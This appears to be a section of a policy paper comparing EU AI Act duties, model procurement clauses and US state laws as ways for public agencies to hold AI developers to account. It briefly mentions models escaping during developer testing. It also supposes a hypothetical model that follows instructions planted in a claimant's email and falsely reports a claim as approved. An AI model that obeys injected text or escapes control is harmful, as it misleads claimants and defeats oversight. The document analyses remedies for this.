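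The investigation has exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them. Many of the Act's duties concern models already on the market. If the Commission can't act on what happens inside a laboratory before release, the Act, like procurement contracts, will miss some of the most dangerous work developers do.

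In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about, for instance, test results and computing power.

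The letter is right that someone still has to check whether developers comply with a legal duty. But the AI Office can demand internal records that the benefits agency could not obtain, and it can fine a developer for a false answer. It has also opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations.

Article 89(2) of the EU AI Act allows a company that builds on a model to complain that the developer has breached its duties, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. This partly makes up for a small company's weak bargaining position, though the company may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

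Supervision of application makers is less advanced. The AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model mainly when the same company, or group of companies, made both. If an agency used a developer's own chatbot, the AI Office would supervise both the chatbot and the model. The letter tool comes from a separate company, so a national authority would supervise it. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

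### Model clauses in Europe and elsewhere

Public buyers in the EU still write contracts, and the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) gives them a template. The template is a voluntary working document, not an official position. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also includes a commentary and a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

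The clauses bind the supplier that signs them. In its technical documentation, the supplier must describe any pre-trained system it obtained from another company, how it modified or integrated that system, and the licence or contract covering it. The benefits agency would then know whose model wrote its letters and what terms apply to that model. US agencies often lack this information.

Other clauses are hard to reconcile with a rented model. One requires the supplier to ensure that the data used in development are relevant and representative. According to a note, this presupposes that the supplier or its subcontractors have "full access to the Data Sets", which an application maker that rents a closed model lacks. An optional clause would require the application maker to hand over the source code and data behind the system when a citizen asks for an explanation, but it doesn't have the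 developer's code or data.

The agency may audit the supplier once a year, or after a substantial modification, and may visit its premises and interview its staff. The agency pays for the audit, including a reasonable fee to the supplier, but owes the supplier nothing if the auditors find a breach. These rights apply only to the supplier. The supplier must also repeat its compliance assessment whenever it substantially modifies the system, but it could argue that a new model from the developer isn't its own modification.

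In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the template for leaving the hardest questions to the buyer. The annex on accuracy is blank, and the one on robustness and cybersecurity is nearly blank. This is a serious weakness for small agencies, which would need the most help with these annexes. Leaving an annex blank is partly reasonable, because an acceptable error rate for benefit letters would be far too high for medical software, but the Commission could have supplied worked examples for common uses.

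There is little evidence that buyers use the clauses. The IAPP's contributed article *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as fast becoming a reliable source of best practice for private contracts too, but this is an opinion, not a count of contracts.

Procurement documents in Australia and the United Kingdom also address the company that wants the contract. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for sellers that use AI in their services and for those that build AI systems for government. The UK's procurement policy note PPN 017 suggests questions that buyers can put to bidders, including whether their service uses AI. A developer that supplies the bidder makes no commitment unless the bidder persuades it to sign one.

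### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which are trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their model weights, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks.

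New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Its requirements for published safety plans are similar to California's, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million per violation. These sums are trivial for the largest developers. The laws may be more useful for making developers put their practices in writing, where employees, journalists and buyers can compare them with what the companies do.

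Neither state sets the level of safety that a model must reach. A developer could publish a modest framework, follow it faithfully and comply.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so only Congress or the courts could remove SB 53. Under the order's plan, the federal law would still let states decide how they buy and use AI themselves. If Congress followed that plan, a state could lose its safety law but keep its purchasing rules.

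California has been preparing such rules. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend certifications in which companies seeking state contracts would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These safeguards relate more to how a product behaves than to the catastrophic risks in SB 53, but certification would work for either.

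### Using a contract to ask for proof

An agency can combine the two approaches by using the contract to ask for documents that the law already requires the developer to produce. The benefits agency could require the prime contractor to supply the developer's published safety framework and its latest report under California law, both before the award and with each new version of the model. In Europe, an agency could ask for the information that the application maker receives under Article 53. The contract could also require prompt notice if a regulator finds that the developer has broken the law.

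The developer doesn't have to accept a new term, since it has already written the documents for everybody. The prime contractor only has to state that a document exists and covers the model in the tool, not vouch for training it never saw. It can check that in an afternoon, so it runs little risk of making a false claim to the government. If the developer has published nothing, the agency can choose a tool that runs on another model.

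Some of the European information may be confidential, so the application maker would need the developer's permission to pass it on. An agency also needs someone who can tell a serious safety report from a vague one, although a report that a regulator may examine is likely to be more careful than the fact sheets vendors complete for cities.

A contract term that relies on reports required by law is only as durable as that law. If Congress overrode SB 53, developers could stop publishing the reports. A state could still require them as a condition of its own purchases, but it would again depend on its bargaining power to get them.

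### Variant B under both systems

In variant B, a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never sees a prompt. The comparison below assumes the model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk under EU law.

| Requirement | Under GSA's AI clause | Under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data | Binds the cloud company through flow-down | Binds the cloud company by statute and requires matching contracts |
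| Securing systems | Limits which models the contractor may use | Developer must also protect the model itself |
| Testing, disclosure and behaviour of the model | Prime contractor must report harmful changes | Developer must tell the application maker about the model's limits |
| Training and release practices | Developer owes nothing | Developer must summarise its training content, test for systemic risks and report serious incidents |

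The EU's General Data Protection Regulation shows that a flow-down can work when a statute requires it. A company that handles personal data for an agency must impose the same data protection duties on any company it brings in, and it stays liable if that company fails to meet them. A cloud company hired this way can't easily refuse these duties, because all its European customers need the same promise.

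Article 25(4) would help less, even if the letter tool were high-risk. The application maker buys access from the cloud company, so the cloud company is the obvious party to the written agreement. The developer could argue that it supplies only the cloud company. Article 53 avoids this problem because the developer owes information to the companies that build on its model, however they obtained access.

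Suppose the developer releases the version that sometimes follows instructions in a claimant's email and falsely says that the claim was approved. GSA's clause entitles the agency to notice and lets it suspend the tool, but the developer has no duty to explain what it knew.

Under EU law, the developer must keep its information about the model up to date. If it left out a serious weakness it knew about, the application maker could complain to the Commission. The duty to test for systemic risks would probably not help, because false benefit letters are much less serious than a systemic risk such as a large-scale cyberattack. The agency can't use the application maker's complaint process because it did not build the tool. It could go to the national authority, which can ask the AI Office to obtain information from the developer.

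That route might eventually show what the developer knew and lead to a fine, but the fine would go into public funds, not to the agency. A European agency would still need the right terms in its own contract to stop the letters that day, get its money back or make the application maker switch to a safer model.
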